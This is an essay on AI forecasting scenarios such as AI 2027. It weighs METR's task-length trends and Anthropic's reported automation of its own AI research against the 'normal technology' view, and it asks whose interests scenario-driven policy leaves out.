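In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that people had apparently come around to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. Their thesis is about how society takes up AI, so a single model, whether weak or impressive, does little to confirm or refute it.

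Models did improve quickly in 2026. The research organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. AI 2027 relied on METR's finding that this length had been doubling every four months since 2024. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 89 days, and in May it rated one model at 16 hours or more, the most its tests can reliably measure.

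AI 2027 imagines a superhuman coder that could handle tasks that take a person years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, seven doublings from METR's 16 hours. Counting from May 2026 at the two rates above, the trend would reach one year's work between January and September 2028, about 10 to 18 months after the scenario's date. Meeting AI 2027's threshold of 80 per cent success would take longer, because METR's 16 hours is for tasks that the model completes half the time. The trend is somewhat slower than in AI 2027, but it does not support the expectation that AI's abilities would level off.

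It also doesn't show how soon a hospital would start using such a coder. Most companies have been slow to automate, which so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

Their account looks weakest inside the AI companies, which can adopt the technology as soon as they invent it. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI substantially automates over half of AI research. The two measures may not match exactly, but the comparison would be hard to avoid after a few more months of similar growth.

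A takeoff like the one in AI 2027 requires fast adoption only in AI research. Hospitals, ports and tax offices could keep using old technology throughout. Slow adoption elsewhere would preserve jobs and workers' leverage over how employers use AI for longer, but it would not give those workers a way to stop OpenBrain.

### Who gets consulted

Critics who say scenarios include too few kinds of actors often add that scenarios affect policy, so people left out of the scenarios are also left out of real decisions. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly claims that belief in imminent AGI has shaped investment, government policy and economic expectations. Sarma and colleagues write that analyses of takeoff increasingly influence expectations and investment. Both claims are plausible, and Citrini Research's memo may have moved share prices for a week. But Sarma and colleagues also say that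 decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, and it is hard to tell what a government would have done if nobody had published any.

Vice President J. D. Vance said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. The officials in AI 2027 reason the same way, but the argument is common in Washington, so he may not have got it from the scenario. He also thought the Catholic Church was better placed than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI, so he was considering actors beyond the scenario's main characters.

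Writing a scenario seems to get people invited to comment on other people's scenarios. Kokotajlo advised the Centre for Future Generations, and both he and Narayanan are among the 20 people Sarma and colleagues thank for their feedback. But both men know a lot about AI and would probably have received some of these invitations anyway.

The clearest example of a story that influenced who took charge dates from June 1983, when President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked the country's most senior general whether that could really happen, and the general reported back that the problem was much worse. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive that gave the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, a leading role in protecting government computers, including civilian ones. The danger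 was real, but Reagan had put his question to the military, and the security services gained power as a result. Businesses, civil liberties groups and members of Congress objected, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that put a civilian agency in charge of protecting most civilian government systems.

A scenario can mislead planners in this way even if it gets every event right. A labour ministry that plans from Citrini Research's memo will prepare for millions of unemployed people and may well have payments ready for them. But the workers who have confronted companies over AI mostly wanted other things. The writers wanted credit and control over their scripts, Samsung's staff wanted a share of the profits, and the moderators in Nairobi wanted better conditions and the right to take Meta to court. The ministry would know about these demands only if it had asked, and meeting them would not have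 delayed any model.
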